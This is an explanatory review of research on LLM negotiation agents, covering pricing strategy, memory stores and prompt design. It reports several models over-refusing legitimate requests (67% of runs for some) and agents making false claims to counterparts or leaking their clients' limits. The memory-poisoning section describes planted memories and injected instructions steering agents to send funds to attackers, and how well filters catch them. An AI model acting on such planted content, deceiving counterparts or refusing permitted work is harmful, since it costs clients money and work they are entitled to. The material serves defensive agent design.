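Knowing the buyer's priorities made the seller worse off. The seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, even though the buyer had learned nothing new. The share of talks that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%. When only the buyer had the summary, the buyer's score rose by 0.016. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, the informed seller lost only 0.016, but the buyer still gained 0.070.

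The prompt did tell informed agents to treat the other side's critical items as leverage and never to concede them without getting something in return. The models' written reasoning also shows that they knew what the other side wanted. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers scored above 0.7 for accuracy about the seller's main preferences. That score is less impressive because their prompt listed those preferences, but uninformed agents also beat chance, so the models did infer something from the conversation.

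The agents mostly failed to ask for something in return when they made a concession. When sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when buyers gave way instead. The prompt may have encouraged this generosity by telling both sides that making a deal is important and that any deal above their limit beats no deal.

In a follow-up test, both agents had to fill in a template before each offer, naming one thing to concede, one thing to demand in return, and the package that combined them. Among informed agents, the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offers a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller answers by adding accessories and asking for a $5,000 trade-in. Each package makes sense alone, but the two sides push the trade-in value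 in opposite directions, and neither responds to the other's proposed exchange.

A better opponent model may therefore not help a modular agent whose planner runs on a language model, and may even make it negotiate worse. A solver like ASTRA's might help, because it puts the partner's priorities directly into the calculation, so the planner always uses them. Nobody has yet run that solver on the car task, so we don't know whether it would close the gap.

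The first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than either side's priorities did. Other models show the same weakness. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT and Gemini families by having them haggle over a camera. When the seller opened at $520 instead of $550, the average price fell by between $5 and $15 in all three comparisons. Letting the buyer open lowered it further in two of the three. These were old models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer ones may be less affected by the opening price. Still, the results suggest that an agent whose model sets the price shouldn't start from a $1,050 list price, which a concession schedule doesn't use at all.

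### Deals worse than no deal

Getting a mediocre price is a smaller problem than accepting a contract that the client should have refused. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, counted such contracts in a large experiment with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the experiment, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment over at most ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether its average demand is 40 or 80 units.

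The agents had no planner or safety check in code. Each agent's prompt contained the profit formulas and an instruction to reject any contract that would lose money. An agent that reached no deal earned zero, so a loss-making contract was worse. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations across all their experiments, including 2,160 in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

Liang and Xu compared these results with a Bayesian benchmark, a game-theory solution in which each side bargains as well as it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs after every offer. Bargainers following the benchmark would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 but still captured 95.4% of the available value. That falls to 66.2% if each extra round shrinks the payoff, as it did in the benchmark. The higher figure seems more relevant for software, because a round takes seconds, and Liang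 and Xu call the discounted figure a stress test.

Reliability varied widely around this average. Negotiations ended in a loss-making contract 0.0% of the time for the flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max), 0.6% for the middle tier and 19.2% for the weakest. Within the weakest tier, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini-2.5-Flash may have done better because it is the only one of the three that reasons before it answers, but the other two are also the oldest models in the study, so their age could explain the difference just as well.

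Flagship models from different companies also produced loss-making contracts when they bargained with each other, but only in 3 of 1,440 negotiations, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Even at that low rate, a company that automates tens of thousands of purchases would see dozens of such contracts.

Most of the errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue. A buyer who expects average demand of 40 units and orders 40 might expect revenue of 40 × $60 = $2,400 and think that a payment of $2,300 leaves $100 of profit. But sales can't exceed the order, so months of high demand can't make up for months of low demand. With the experiment's standard deviation of 10 units in demand, average sales are about 36 units. Expected revenue is then about $2,161, and the contract loses about $139 on average.

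The hotel client's limit is easier to enforce because code only has to compare one price with $1,000. A check on the buyer's contract needs the right formula for expected sales. If the developer had multiplied the order by the retail price instead, the check would have approved the $2,300.

In the same experiment, models followed instructions about patience only loosely. Each prompt stated how much both sides lost by waiting, and this affected the split of the gains far more than the choice of model tier did. When delay hurt the seller most, theory gives the buyer about 91% of the gains, but the models gave the buyer 71%. When delay hurt the buyer most, theory gives the buyer about 13%, but the models gave 40%. The shares moved in the right direction but stayed closer to an even split than theory predicts. Telling a model to hold out will therefore have only some of the intended effect, unlike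 lowering β in a formula, which produces exactly the curve that β describes.

### Does separating strategy from wording improve results?

In the 2018 Craigslist system, separating strategy from wording improved the language but not the strategy. The studies with LLMs report better bargaining, but their headline numbers are less direct evidence that the separation helps than they appear to be.

ASTRA's comparison, run on GPT-4o, adds a solver, a simulated partner and a list of tactics all at once, so its results can't be attributed to separation alone. The strategy-tool experiment shows that good advice helps a model, but it doesn't show that separation helps, because o4-mini still made the final decision and the opponents were programs that exchanged offers as data, so wording had no effect on them.

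The freight study has the cleanest comparison. In 3,375 negotiations, Nguyen and colleagues compared their pricing formula with GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model that received the same limits and target but chose its own prices. Agreement rates and savings were similar, so the broker gave up little or nothing on either measure by using the formula instead of this model. The formula also gave the broker offers that never go backwards and a recorded reason for every price. However, the loads were synthetic, the trucking firms in that test followed scripts, and two of the three researchers work for a freight company.

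There is also evidence that when one model writes the messages and chooses the numbers, the messages affect the numbers. Liang and Xu repeated their experiment without conversation, so the agents exchanged only quantities and payments. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share of the profit rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's stronger models, the split shifted towards the seller instead. Whether either shift helps the client depends on which side the client is on, but a planner written in code would have chosen the same prices in both versions.

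A separate planner has less room to improve a stronger model. The flagships in the supply-chain study captured 98.9% of the available value without one, and the clearest gains from adding one were with GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are now well behind the frontier. None of these studies used a leading model from the second half of 2026. For a client with a current frontier model, a separate planner may bring little or no price advantage.

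Predictability is the better argument for separating pricing from wording. When two copies of the same model bargained in the supply-chain experiment, buyers kept about 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. If a company lets a model choose its prices, switching to another model provider may therefore change how hard its agent bargains, even though nobody decided to change that. If a formula sets the price, the switch changes only the wording.

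## What do memory and knowledge bases add, and how do they fail?

A concession schedule needs only an opening offer, a ceiling and a clock. The agent also needs memory to use the results of earlier bookings, and a knowledge base of reference material, such as price lists and policies, to look up facts like the $60 price of breakfast. This information can improve its offers, but the agent usually acts on it without checking it again, so one false or outdated entry can affect many later deals.

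### What the agent keeps

A negotiation agent can keep four kinds of information:

| Store | Example | What writes it | How the agent finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The hotel's "I could do 950" | The program adds every message | It reads the whole text, or a summary of the older part |
| Past deals | "March: $940, late checkout promised but refused" | The program, after the deal and again after the stay | Search by hotel, product or similar wording |
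| Opponent model | "Comes down about $14 a round, keeps most promises" | A formula or a language model, after each move or deal | Lookup by the hotel's name |
| Reference knowledge | "Breakfast: $60 per stay" | The client, the developer or an import from a website | Lookup by item, or search |

The agent doesn't need to score messages by importance while the whole transcript fits in the prompt. When the transcript gets too long, a model replaces the older messages with a summary of what it judges important. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. A hotel that mentions its "usual resort fee" in every message may therefore get the fee into the summary, while a condition it mentioned only once is left out.

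Records of past deals remain after a negotiation ends, and there may soon be too many to fit in one prompt. Many systems select records by their similarity to the current request. Software turns the request and each record into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the closest matches. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems, in which a search returns roughly 5 to 20 items, and some systems add linked records to the results. Among the five, A-MEM can rewrite old notes when new material arrives, while Mem0, in the version tested, only adds new facts.

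The opponent model is much smaller because the agent revises a few numbers or notes about each counterpart instead of adding a record every time. Reference knowledge should not change during a negotiation. Exact lookup works well for prices, and search is more useful for policies written in prose, such as a rule on when the client accepts a non-refundable room.

### Scoring memories by what was delivered

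*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) introduces TACTIC, an agent that learns from past deals, and a simulated world to test it in. Six countries trade goods for five years. Once a year, pairs of countries negotiate over tariffs and over how much of a product one will import from the other. When both sides sign, code checks the terms and applies them, and at the end of each quarter it calculates how much trade takes place. Each country's final score, from 0 to 100, combines growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance, and import and export targets.

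TACTIC's main modules are experience memory, an opponent model, a planner and a reflection module. Experience memory records the other party to each proposal, the terms, whether both sides signed, and what happened afterwards. A formula scores each record by whether the terms were valid, how far they closed the gap to a trade target, and how they affected the economy. Friendly talks that delivered nothing therefore score low. Before the next negotiation, the program selects records about the same partner and product, ranks them by score and gives the planner short summaries.

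The opponent model tracks each partner's trustworthiness, predictability and tendency to concede. Fixed rules update these scores based on whether the partner signs, how its demands change and whether it delivers. A partner that signs and then under-delivers is rated less reliable, even if its messages were cooperative. The language model can write notes about a partner but doesn't set the scores. A partner can still influence its scores through its behaviour. For example, it could open at an inflated price and then make large concessions, which would make it look more flexible than it is.

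The planner uses this information to choose a product to focus on, a main demand, a limit on concessions and a fallback. The language model then writes the messages and proposals, and code checks each proposal before signing. After the quarter, the reflection module compares the plan with the results and writes a lesson for later negotiations. In one example, a country asked a partner to buy a larger share of its vehicles and gained almost nothing. In a later run, it offered a smaller, more specific deal on machinery, and the unmet part of its machinery target fell from 22% to 9%.

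The reflection module looks for two kinds of failure. One is what Kong and colleagues call a superficial agreement trap, in which the two sides agree in conversation but never produce valid terms. For example, a hotel sales desk might promise to "take care of breakfast" and then send a booking form that doesn't mention it.

In an execution-binding failure, the terms are valid but deliver little. Suppose an exporter can ship 100 units and has signed deals for 60 with one country and 90 with another. If both have equal priority, the simulation divides the 100 units in proportion to the requests. The second country gets 100 × 90/150 = 60 units, a third less than it agreed to buy. Similarly, an overbooked hotel may move a guest to a worse room. To learn from this, the guest's agent has to add the result of the stay to its record of the deal.

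Kong and colleagues ran 100 games among five types of agent. The three that used a language model all ran on GPT-4o-mini. An agent with only a prompt to reason step by step reached agreement 75% of the time and scored 57.1. A version that also remembered earlier interactions within the same game reached 80% and scored 60.2, while TACTIC reached 85% and scored 68.8. All five agents rank in the same order by agreement rate as by final score, but a larger gap in agreement rate did not always mean a larger gap in score. The prompt-only agent agreed 40 percentage points more often than a simple rule-based agent and scored about 10 points higher, while TACTIC agreed 10 percentage points more often than the prompt-only agent and scored almost 12 points higher.

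The researchers also started with a stripped-down TACTIC and added its modules one at a time:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No adaptive modules | 51.6 |
| Experience memory added | 55.3 |
| Opponent model added | 59.0 |
| Planner added | 63.9 |
| Reflection added (full TACTIC) | 68.8 |

Each addition helped, but the modules may depend on one another, so adding them in a different order could have given each a different share of the gain. The stripped-down version scored below the prompted agent's 57.1, and adding experience memory alone didn't close the gap. This comparison is rough because the two agents faced slightly different opponents, but it suggests that a modular design can make an agent perform worse until it has enough useful information.

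A separate test gives better evidence about memory that lasts between games. Over 20 games against the prompted agent, full TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version with the same modules that carried nothing between games rose from 58.4 to 65.2. Learning across games can't explain the second rise, so the benefit of lasting memory is closer to the final 8-point gap than to TACTIC's full 15-point improvement. The test used only three random seeds.

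These results come from an invented economy with fixed rules and an old model, GPT-4o-mini. Kong and colleagues designed the benchmark and the agent together, and they warn that the benchmark's delayed feedback favours memory and reflection. An agent that haggles over a hotel price and sees the result immediately may gain less from them. Scoring past deals by what the client received would probably help that agent more.

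### Records that are out of date

A correct record can become outdated when a price changes. Suppose the agent's price list still lists breakfast at $60, but the hotel now charges $75. The hotel offers the room for $930 without breakfast, so the agent calculates a total of $990 and accepts. The client will pay $1,005, which is $5 over the ceiling. A commitment check that uses the same price list will miss the error.

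Similarity search doesn't reliably pick the current price, because "breakfast costs $60" and "breakfast costs $75" have almost the same meaning, so it may return either record or both. If each record has a date and a source, code can choose the newer price from the hotel's own list. Policies need dates and sources too, so that if the client lowered their ceiling from $1,000 to $950 last week, the agent doesn't have to choose between two limits that both look valid.

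Scoring records by outcome can keep old ones ranked above newer ones. TACTIC's memory score, as Kong and colleagues describe it, doesn't account for age, so a very successful deal from two years ago could outrank a mediocre one from last month. If the hotel changed owners between the two deals, the newer one is probably the better guide.

TradeWar's tests of sudden change don't show how serious the problem of stale memory is. When TradeWar halved an energy exporter's capacity, TACTIC's score fell by 25.3%, compared with 42.3% for the prompted agent. But the change began in the first quarter, and each condition had separate memory stores, so TACTIC apparently had no older records to mislead it. The result shows that TACTIC coped better than the prompted agent with a harsher economy. A test of stale memory would need to let the agent learn under one set of conditions and then change them.

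An expiry date on a stored fact can force the agent to look it up again. A room rate might expire within hours, while a client's policy on non-refundable rooms could last for months. A price can still change before its expiry date, so the agent can ask the hotel for a current written total that includes breakfast before paying. The commitment check can then use that total instead of the stored price.

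### False records from the other side

A counterpart can also plant a false record in the agent's memory, an attack called memory poisoning. Unlike an instruction in a live message, which has to work while the agent is reading it, a poisoned memory can affect a payment weeks later, when the original message is no longer in the agent's context. The risk is greatest for what *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls autonomous financial agents, which hold assets or payment credentials and execute transactions without human approval for each one.

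*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the attack on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. ElizaOS kept one conversation history for all its users and platforms. The researchers planted a false history through the chat service Discord. When a user on X later asked the agent to transfer funds, it sent them to the attacker's address. That transfer was on a test network, but the agent sent real money in a simpler attack that used only a live message.

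The same researchers built a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks, including transfers and trades. Malicious instructions in outside data almost never worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models they tested, but planted memories worked 55.1% of the time. Even a prompt that required the user's confirmation before a transaction often failed to stop the most persuasive planted memories, some of which claimed that the user had already approved the transaction. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the benchmark placed the false memory directly in the prompt, so it didn't measure how often an attacker could get a false memory stored and retrieved.

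Yang and colleagues measured those steps on newer models. Their agents did a series of ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and team messaging. In the first task, one tool result contained a planted instruction, and the researchers then tracked it through later tasks. In banking, the attacker's goal was a $10 transfer to a chosen account. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna, pooled across the four kinds of work:

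| Memory system | Runs that stored the basic attack | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs affected later: basic attack | Runs affected later: refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |

Most systems stored the false content almost every time, so the differences arose mainly after storage. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the planted text exactly, but its search returned short facts about how people and things were related, which left the text out. In the refined attack, another model repeatedly rewrote the planted text and tested it in a separate environment. With Letta, this made retrieval only slightly more common, but it raised the share of cases in which the agent acted on the retrieved text from 24% to 64%.

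An attacker can also steer retrieval by wording a false message to resemble a request that the user is likely to make. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested this on five agent designs that handled email and calendars. The attacker couldn't see or edit the agent's memory. In one scenario, an email falsely claimed that a colleague's address had changed, and the agent later sent that colleague's mail to the attacker. On average, the agents stored 98% of the false messages, and about 60% of the attacks changed what the agent did.

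These agents didn't make payments, but a false change of address is very similar to a false change of bank details. A hotel, or someone posing as one, also has an advantage over an ordinary attacker because it can expect the agent to look up that hotel's name, prices and payment details. TACTIC's filter wouldn't exclude a false record from the hotel, since the record concerns the right partner and product. TACTIC also ranks records by outcome, which could help, but only if the hotel can't use its messages to set the recorded outcome. Dash and colleagues describe an attack called false precedent insertion, in which the attacker makes up a successful past task for the agent to repeat. A hotel might claim, for example, that the client "paid the deposit by bank transfer last time, as usual."

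A memory that already contains a lot of legitimate material is harder to poison. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, every system retrieved the planted text less often than in comparable runs without those conversations. Letta never acted on the planted text in a later task, but with Memora, the attacker's goal was still achieved at least once in 45% of runs.

### How well do the defences work?

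Filters for malicious instructions miss many false memories because a false statement contains no command. Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection in their attack messages. The model caught 85% of the messages written as orders but 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect prompt injection, caught none of either kind.

Source labels are a more direct defence. Torres and colleagues tested three policies for deciding what an agent may store. In the middle one, a language model gives each possible memory four scores from 0 to 1, for its source, reliability, type and usefulness. Code then calculates:

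usefulness score = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability

risk score = type × (1 − source)

The agent stores a memory if the usefulness score is above 0.4 and the risk score is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, and an untrusted email has a source score of 0.2. An instruction from an untrusted email therefore has a risk score of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the code rejects it.

The formula is much weaker against false facts. If an untrusted email announces new bank details, the model might classify them as contact information, which has a type score of 0.1. The risk score is then 0.08 (0.1 × 0.8). If the model also rates the details as essential, the usefulness score is 0.6 even with a reliability of 0 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0), and the agent stores them. A false price counts as a fact, which has a type score of 0, so its risk score is always 0. This may help explain why the middle policy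 still admitted at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Under the strictest policy, a model applies a seven-item checklist, which also covers whether a memory could change the agent's behaviour and whether anyone can verify it. A second model then looks for signs that the message has manipulated the first. This policy admitted about 15% of the attacks with three of the four models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that struggled with the format. When the researchers added a screen that checked memories again at retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded with the three stronger models, and about 20% with Llama. With these defences, the answers of agents using A-MEM matched the reference answers slightly less closely, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

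A failure rate near 12% is still high for payments. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 72% of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, but the attackers in the study knew nothing about the defence, and informed attackers would presumably do better.

Limits on what can be written to memory can be stricter if code enforces them. The code could let the hotel's messages update only the hotel's latest offer. Bank details, the client's ceiling and the record of whether the hotel delivered would each have to come from another source. This is less convenient, because the hotel can't correct its own bank details by email, but the tradeoff seems reasonable. The commitment check should also take the payee from a record that the counterpart can't change.

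Storing only selected facts is a weaker limit. Mem0 does this, and it stored the basic attack less often than the other systems in Yang's comparison. But *MemPoison* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95% for an attack designed to survive such selection. The attack still worked when defenders paraphrased the text or filtered out unusual wording.

Yang and colleagues didn't test expiry dates, but their results suggest that these might be most useful in Letta, which keeps a block of core memory in every prompt. In long runs that mixed different kinds of work, the attack's effect on later tasks declined over time in the other four systems but not in Letta. An expiry date wouldn't stop an agent from using a false record before that date.

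Expiry dates also have to apply to copies. An agent that acts on a false record may save a new record of what it did. In A-MEM, after the refined attack, of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned content, 63% retrieved at least one such copy or a record that the agent had rewritten. Deleting the original would not remove these. A copy should therefore inherit the original's expiry date and source label. Otherwise, a false claim from a hotel's email can appear to come from the agent itself.

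Training the model to resist planted memories may help too. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B on blockchain requests with false memories added, and the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. They tested only 31 single-step tasks and 121 attacks, and the attacks were of the same general kind as those used in training. A model trained this way could still act on a plausible false price in its memory.

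### One client's secrets in another client's talks

The ElizaOS attack worked across users because they all shared one memory. A shared memory can also leak information from one client's records into another client's negotiation. Patlan and colleagues demonstrated contamination between users but not this kind of leak, and Dash and colleagues excluded shared stores from their study, so these studies provide little evidence about how often such leaks happen.

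Suppose a travel agency uses one agent for all its clients. After the first booking, the agent saves "ceiling $1,000, paid $925". When a second client wants the same hotel, the agent searches for past deals with it. The first client's record matches closely, so it goes into the prompt for the second negotiation. If the generator mentions the saved ceiling, the hotel learns the first client's limit. In procurement, the second client might be a competitor of the first, and even the price paid could be confidential.

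It is safest to keep a separate store for each client. If clients share a database, code should add the client's identity to every search, and the language model should not be able to change it. TACTIC filters records by partner and product, which is enough when each country keeps its own memory, but a travel agency would also need to filter by client.

A record can be unsafe to share even with names removed. A reflection module might write the lesson "this hotel settles at $925 if the buyer holds out", which omits the client's name but reveals the price. Yet this kind of lesson would help the next client. The agency could share public list prices freely and share results only as averages over many bookings. An average over two bookings is not enough, because if it is $930 and the second client knows they paid $935, they can work out that the first client paid $925.

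## How are the prompts assembled, and what can they give away?

Separate stores keep one client's secrets out of another client's talks. The agent also has to keep its own client's secrets from the hotel, and that depends largely on the prompt builder, which is usually ordinary code that joins pieces of text in a fixed order. A full prompt for the hotel agent might contain these pieces:

| Piece | Hotel example | When it changes | What it could give away |
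|---|---|---|---|
| Role and rules | "You negotiate for a traveller. Be brief." | Rarely | The agent's strategy |
| Private preferences | "Ceiling $1,000, quiet room preferred" | When the client changes them | The limit and the priorities |
| Retrieved memory | "March: paid $940" | Every turn | What the client paid before |
| Dialogue history | The messages so far | Every turn | Nothing, since the hotel has read them |
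| Current offer | "$950, breakfast separate" | Every turn | Nothing |
| Chosen move | "Offer $930" | Every turn | Nothing beyond the offer itself |
| Output format | A price field and a message field | Rarely | Nothing |

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, the car-haggling study, prints its whole template. The program sorts each side's preferences by weight and labels them critical (above 0.6), important (above 0.3) or flexible. The prompt includes the labels but not the weights, so the model can't reveal the weights. But the prompt also includes the agent's own price range, which for a buyer includes the highest price it may pay. The template tells the model to keep JSON (the data format of its replies), technical details and utility scores out of the dialogue, but doesn't tell it to keep the price range out.

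The negmas-llm software library gives the model even more information. According to negmas-llm's *Overview*, the system prompt holds the issues, the time limits, the reply format and the agent's utility function, a formula that scores each possible deal. It also holds the partner's formula if the developer has it. Each round adds the current offer, its calculated value to both sides and the conversation. The model returns a decision, an outcome and an optional text explanation. If the developer forwards that text to the other side, the agent's formula stays private only if the model leaves it out of the explanation.

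### Who gets to see the $1,000?

A generator can reveal the client's ceiling only if the ceiling is in its prompt. If the prompt builder writes "The ceiling is $1,000. Offer $930" instead of just "Offer $930", the generator can reveal the $1,000 figure when the hotel asks for the client's absolute maximum.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a used-car sale. The seller's instructions set a minimum price of $12,000 and tell the agent not to reveal it. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent replies that the seller would go as low as $12,000.

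An agent can reveal its client's minimum without being asked. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents that negotiated for consumers against a scripted counterpart. In one run, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit on a disputed bill. The agent asked for $165 but said in the same message that the client would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The provider paid $145.

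Liu also measured how much such a sentence worsens the client's deal, on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the client's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get. A rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but this fell to 0.00 when Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else. If the best price available to the hotel client is $910, a score of 0.70 means paying $1,000 − 0.70 × $90 = $937, so the sentence would cost the client $63. This is a worst case, because Liu's counterpart always offers exactly the disclosed limit and then holds firm. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know.

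The prompt builder also has to keep the ceiling out of any planner's notes and retrieved records that it passes to the generator.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that restricting access to data isn't enough, because a procurement agent needs its company's price limits to reason about an offer. It proposes checking each outgoing message against a policy based on who will receive it, whether it contains restricted information and whether it is binding. Planners need the limit for this reasoning, but most generators don't, so it makes sense to withhold it from the generator and check its messages too. A filter that blocks "$1,000" is easy to build, but it would miss "a grand" or "we still have some room".

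### What does withholding cost?

A generator that doesn't have the price ceiling can't respond to new terms by itself. If the hotel offers $960 with breakfast and late checkout, the message has to go back through the parser and the planner before the agent can reply usefully. This adds a step, but a modular agent should work this way anyway.

Invented limits are a bigger problem. If the hotel asks whether $930 is the client's limit, the generator may confirm it, because nothing in its prompt contradicts this. When the planner offers $945 on the next turn, the hotel learns not to believe the agent. The planner should give the generator an answer along with the price, such as "I can't discuss my client's budget."

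Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared results with and without the client's private values in the agent's prompt, across 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games. When the prompt left the values out, the agent could ask a simulated client over a private channel. Compared with having the values in the prompt, the average payout was 0.3% lower when the client answered only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" and 13.7% higher when the client gave real answers.

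These agents lost almost nothing on average when they didn't have the private values. But problems such as false claims to the counterpart became about twice as common with a client present, and the increase persisted when the client was passive. In one case, an agent threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. Pan and colleagues attribute the increase to the client's presence, but their design also removes the private values from the prompt when it adds the client, so the agents may have been filling gaps in what they knew.

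Asking the client for the ceiling doesn't keep it secret for long, because the answer then sits in the agent's context. A yes-or-no question reveals less. The agent can ask the client, or code that knows the ceiling, whether $960 is acceptable. The code should answer only about offers that have actually been made, because a model that could ask about any price could find a ceiling within a $200 range to the nearest dollar in eight questions.

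### Offers that reveal the limit

Even if no message contains the ceiling, the hotel may be able to calculate it from the offers. On the slow concession schedule from earlier, the agent opens at $800 and offers $850 in round 5. A hotel that knows the formula and the deadline knows that this $50 increase is 25% of the agent's range, so the range is $200 and the ceiling is $1,000. The hotel doesn't need to know in advance how fast the agent concedes, because it can work that out from two offers.

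*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives an example of how offers can reveal a buyer's budget. A buyer of health insurance offers $2,600, $2,850 and then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first. If the increases keep shrinking at that rate, the offers level off at about $3,017, close to the buyer's actual budget of $3,000.

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of software to predict the limit from the offers. The software came within $300, or 5% of the range, in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle would succeed about 10% of the time. All the simulated agents used the same formula, which makes the task easier. A single hotel that meets many different agents would find it harder, but a large chain that deals with the same popular agent thousands of times would be in much the same position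 as Rani's software.

The proposed defence adds a random amount to each offer, large at first and smaller later. If the $850 offer becomes $838, the hotel calculates a ceiling of $952, and if it becomes $871, the hotel calculates $1,084. In Rani's simulations, this cut the predictors' accuracy to between 33% and 40%. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 43% more rounds. The final price divided by the limit, which Rani uses as a measure of benefit, rose from 0.890 to 0.908, but for a buyer this means paying slightly more.

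Random offers also need an upper bound. If the code lowers every offer above the client's $1,000 limit to $1,000, several late offers may land on exactly that figure and reveal the limit. Rani suggests using a public number at or above the limit instead. For the hotel agent that could be the $1,050 list price, but the agent might then offer $1,020, which its client won't pay. It seems better to end the schedule at a target below the limit, say $960, based on what similar rooms cost. A hotel that works backwards from the offers then finds $960 instead of the client's limit. The drawback is that the agent needs a separate rule for going higher when the lowest price the hotel will accept turns out to be $970.

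Language models also reveal information through their offers. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, buyers who made the first offer asked for an average of 41.6 units when their private demand was low and 77.8 when it was high, so a seller could usually have inferred the demand level from that offer alone.

Sellers can learn to use such signs. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a seller agent to find which of three buyers had the largest hidden budget. All the buyers had to open at 25% to 30% of the list price, whatever their budgets. In a sample transcript, two buyers never raise their bids, so the seller spends its remaining messages on the third and closes the deal with that buyer, who did have the largest budget.

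### Private notes and public messages

When one model both plans and writes, the developer can still ask it to keep its reasoning separate from its message. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, using some of the first complex negotiation games for language models. Six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. They must settle five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept.

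On each turn, the model writes a secret scratchpad in which it calculates scores and guesses what the other parties want. It then writes a public answer and a secret plan for its next turn. Tags mark each part, so the program can show the other parties only the public answer and return the plan to the same agent later. The plan matters because the agent sees only the last six public answers. In one comparison with GPT-4, removing the plan reduced the share of games ending in a successful deal from 45% to 28%.

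The instructions told agents not to reveal their scores. GPT-4 never revealed them in its public answers, but GPT-3.5 did in 25% of its answers, Llama 2 70B in 22%, and the newer Llama 3 70B in 2%. All four models had a private scratchpad, but this wasn't enough on its own to prevent leaks, since the model still had the secret scores in its context when it wrote the public answer.

The bargaining prompt in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) uses the same arrangement. The model sees its private value and returns one data object with a public "message" field and a private "reasoning" field, which the program has to separate. If a reply is in the wrong format and the program forwards all of it, the counterpart also gets the reasoning. Safer code sends only the contents of the message field, and sends nothing if the field is missing.

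### How often do agents give secrets away?

Three tests from 2025 and 2026 measured this in different situations. In *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), groups of three to seven agents tried to agree on things like budgets and admissions, with no attacker involved. Li and Shi had a language model probe and pressure the agent for facts it was supposed to withhold. Liu's scripted counterpart used seven tactics, from friendly to hostile.

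| Test | What counts as disclosure | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues | Stating or hinting at a private fact despite instructions | 25.0% of facts (GPT-5) to 56.0% (GPT-4) |
| Li and Shi | Revealing a withheld fact | 12% of runs for nine models, 3% for three others |
| Liu | Stating the client's limit as a limit | 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model |

The percentages aren't comparable. Most of the leaks Juneja and colleagues counted were hints, and GPT-5 disclosed only 5.0% of the facts in full. Their scenarios also make private facts relevant to the solution, so an agent that doesn't mention them may not reach a deal. Explicit instructions still helped less than one might hope. Without them, GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of the facts.

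Liu's results suggest that most disclosure of limits is accidental. When the counterpart tried to draw out private information, sometimes including the limit, agents stated the limit only 1 percentage point more often than when the counterpart was cooperative. 16 of the 17 models disclosed the client's limit more often than they broke it. Code that blocks unauthorised deals didn't reduce disclosure, because it doesn't read messages. However, instructions hidden in the counterpart's messages extracted identity details quite often. Liu tested only open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters and mostly turned their reasoning off, so leading models may well do better.

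A model can also avoid leaks by refusing too much. In Li and Shi's test, the three models with a 3% leak rate (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B) failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% of runs. The other nine models failed in 14%. GPT-5 has a low leak rate in this test but looks leaky in the one by Juneja and colleagues, which is a good reason not to rely on a single leak rate for any model.

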